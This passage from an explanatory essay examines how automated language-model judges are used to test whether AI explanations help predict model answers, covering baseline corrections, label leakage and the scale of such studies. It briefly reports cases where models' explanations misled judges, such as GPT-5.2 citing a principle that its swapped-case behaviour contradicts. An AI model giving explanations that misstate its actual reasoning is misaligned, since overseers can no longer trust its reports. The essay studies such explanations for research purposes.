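| correct, out of those on which it made a guess | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Suppose GPT-4.1 had tossed a coin whenever it declined. Its accuracy would have been

without explanations: 66.0 + 23.2 / 2 = 77.6%

with explanations: 80.9 + 8.1 / 2 ≈ 85.0%

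The gain shrinks from 15 points to about 7, so about half of it came from the judge's greater willingness to guess. The questions with added facts fit this account. GPT-4.1 made a guess on about 96% of them even without explanations, and there its gain was only about one point. (The published results also contain errors. In one condition with a replaced word, GPT-4.1 supposedly got more questions right than it made guesses on.)

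The judges also often disagreed with people about individual answers. Hong and Roth report that a language model gave the same prediction as people about 60% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The paper's breakdown shows that the 60% figure is for the weaker judge and that the stronger one averages 57%, so a judge that predicts the model better is evidently not always a better substitute for a person.

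### Matching mistakes without knowing the model

An automated judge can even do well without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed this with a forward test in which language models predicted the decisions of smaller text classifiers. One classifier, for example, labels the subject of a short biography as a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Normally the judge is given 20 texts with the classifier's decisions, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. When the judge was given only the task and the names of the classes, it still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

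That is more impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. If the judge matches a share c of the classifier's correct decisions and a share e of its errors, then

score = 0.5 × c + 0.5 × e

A judge that always gives the true class has c = 1 and e = 0, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, even a judge that matches every correct decision needs

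e = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4

The judge predicted at least 40% of the mistakes of a classifier it knew nothing about, and more if it failed to match some of the classifier's correct decisions.

The most likely reason is that the same texts were hard for both the judge and the classifier. For example, both could label a surgeon's biography "physician" if it is mostly about caring for patients on a ward. The judge would then predict the classifier's output correctly by making the same mistake, much as people can predict a model's output from their own intuitions about the subject.

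Explanations changed the scores very little. Lists of concepts that influence the classifier were the most useful kind, and they generally added one to three points for three of the four judges. The fourth judge did worse with explanations. With film reviews, judges that knew only the class names gave the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so they matched the classifier on only about half of the texts. The researchers also told one judge to reproduce the classifier's decisions even where the judge would disagree, and its scores generally fell.

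Poché and colleagues suspect that judges mostly solve the classification task themselves, because that is easier than working out how another program solves it. They add that the explanations may also have contained little useful information. The judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger judges may behave differently.

The same shortcut is available on StrategyQA. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a judge that can answer the questions correctly could predict many of the models' answers without explanations. Subtracting the judge's accuracy without explanations removes this advantage from the gain. But a judge that is already accurate has less room to improve, and a judge that ignores explanations will show no gain even when they are good.

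### When hidden labels leak

Researchers hid the class names to stop judges from solving the task themselves. The judge sees "Class_0" instead of "surgeon" and has to work out from the examples what the label means. Without examples or explanations, it can only guess.

Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that gives the name of each class as the concept behind it, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the judge could see the class names, this did no better than having no explanation. When the names were hidden, it revealed that Class_0 means "surgeon" and beat every genuine method. Its average score was 0.138 higher than without explanations and 0.022 higher than with the best genuine method. It scored well because it revealed the labels, although it contained nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. Deleting the word "surgeon"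 would not solve the problem, because a synonym or a description can also reveal the label.

Their experiments had two baselines without explanations. In one, the judge saw only the task and the class names, and in the other it also saw examples with the classifier's decisions. They recommend that researchers who hide the class names also test an explanation that only leaks the labels. If a genuine method does no better than this explanation, its score may reflect only the leak.

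They also recommend testing on many of the model's errors, using several judges and reporting their results separately, and choosing tasks that a judge cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. The curves that Baer and colleagues drew would be a good choice, since nobody knows in advance what a "class A" curve looks like.

### The case for automated judges

The main argument for automated judges is scale. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions on subjects such as whether a patient has heart disease, and a panel of five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers to similar cases. With 7,000 pairs of cases, and predictions with and without explanations, this comes to

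18 × 7,000 × 5 × 2 = 1,260,000 predictions

The volunteers in Hong and Roth's study made about 50 predictions each, so the same experiment would have needed some 25,000 people.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues calculated that this was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, using the same baseline correction as in the example of Anna's predictions. They also had the judges read explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when they came from stronger models. So the models' own explanations probably contained some information specific to those models, and the gain did not come just from reading any sensible text about the case.

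Explanations misled all five judges in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Researchers can find examples like this without having a person make the predictions.

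Chen and colleagues also found evidence that language models can judge much as people do. On StrategyQA, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 among people. When the models had to choose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another (0.30 against 0.27). This second result is weak evidence, because people agreed so little with one another that a judge could easily match their level of agreement.

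The StrategyQA figure is much better than Hong and Roth's 60%, which would be a kappa of about 0.2 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The instructions may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used workers who had passed an exam and told them to infer only what followed from the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess even when nothing followed. A language model may therefore substitute well for people who apply a strict rule, but poorly for people who form their own impression of a model.

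A judge whose individual answers differ from people's could still be useful if the explanations that help it most are also the ones that help people most. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares a trained program with people in this way, partly using results from Hase and Bansal's forward test. Researchers could use a program that passed such a comparison to discard unpromising explanations before paying for an experiment with people.

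Automated judges don't always agree with one another, however. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports tests with five judges of widely varying strength, in which the ordinary explanations of two language models did not improve predictions. The paper suggests that this result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. After additional training, the two models' explanations helped weak judges but made strong judges less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing only a weak judge would therefore have made the training look successful.

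### When no person took part

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people) and its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal). If an automated judge predicts a model's answers better with an explanation than without it, that is evidence of faithfulness, because the explanation contained information about those answers that the judge lacked and could use. Mayne and colleagues therefore present their score as a measure of faithfulness.

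Faithful information may still be useless to people. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of all the model's weights, which is perfectly faithful by definition, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. An explanation may also help a person even if a judge ignores it because the judge can already answer the question.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, a test with only automated judges is a functionally-grounded evaluation, like counting the rules in a loan model, and needs validation with people. The automated scores for network units passed such a check for the narrow task of matching pictures. To validate automated judges of language models' explanations, researchers would need to give people and the automated judges the same questions and the same answer choices, including whether they can decline to answer. Hong and Roth nearly did this, but only their automated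 judges could decline, so their results can't show how much of the difference between 2 points and 15 is due to using language models instead of people as judges.
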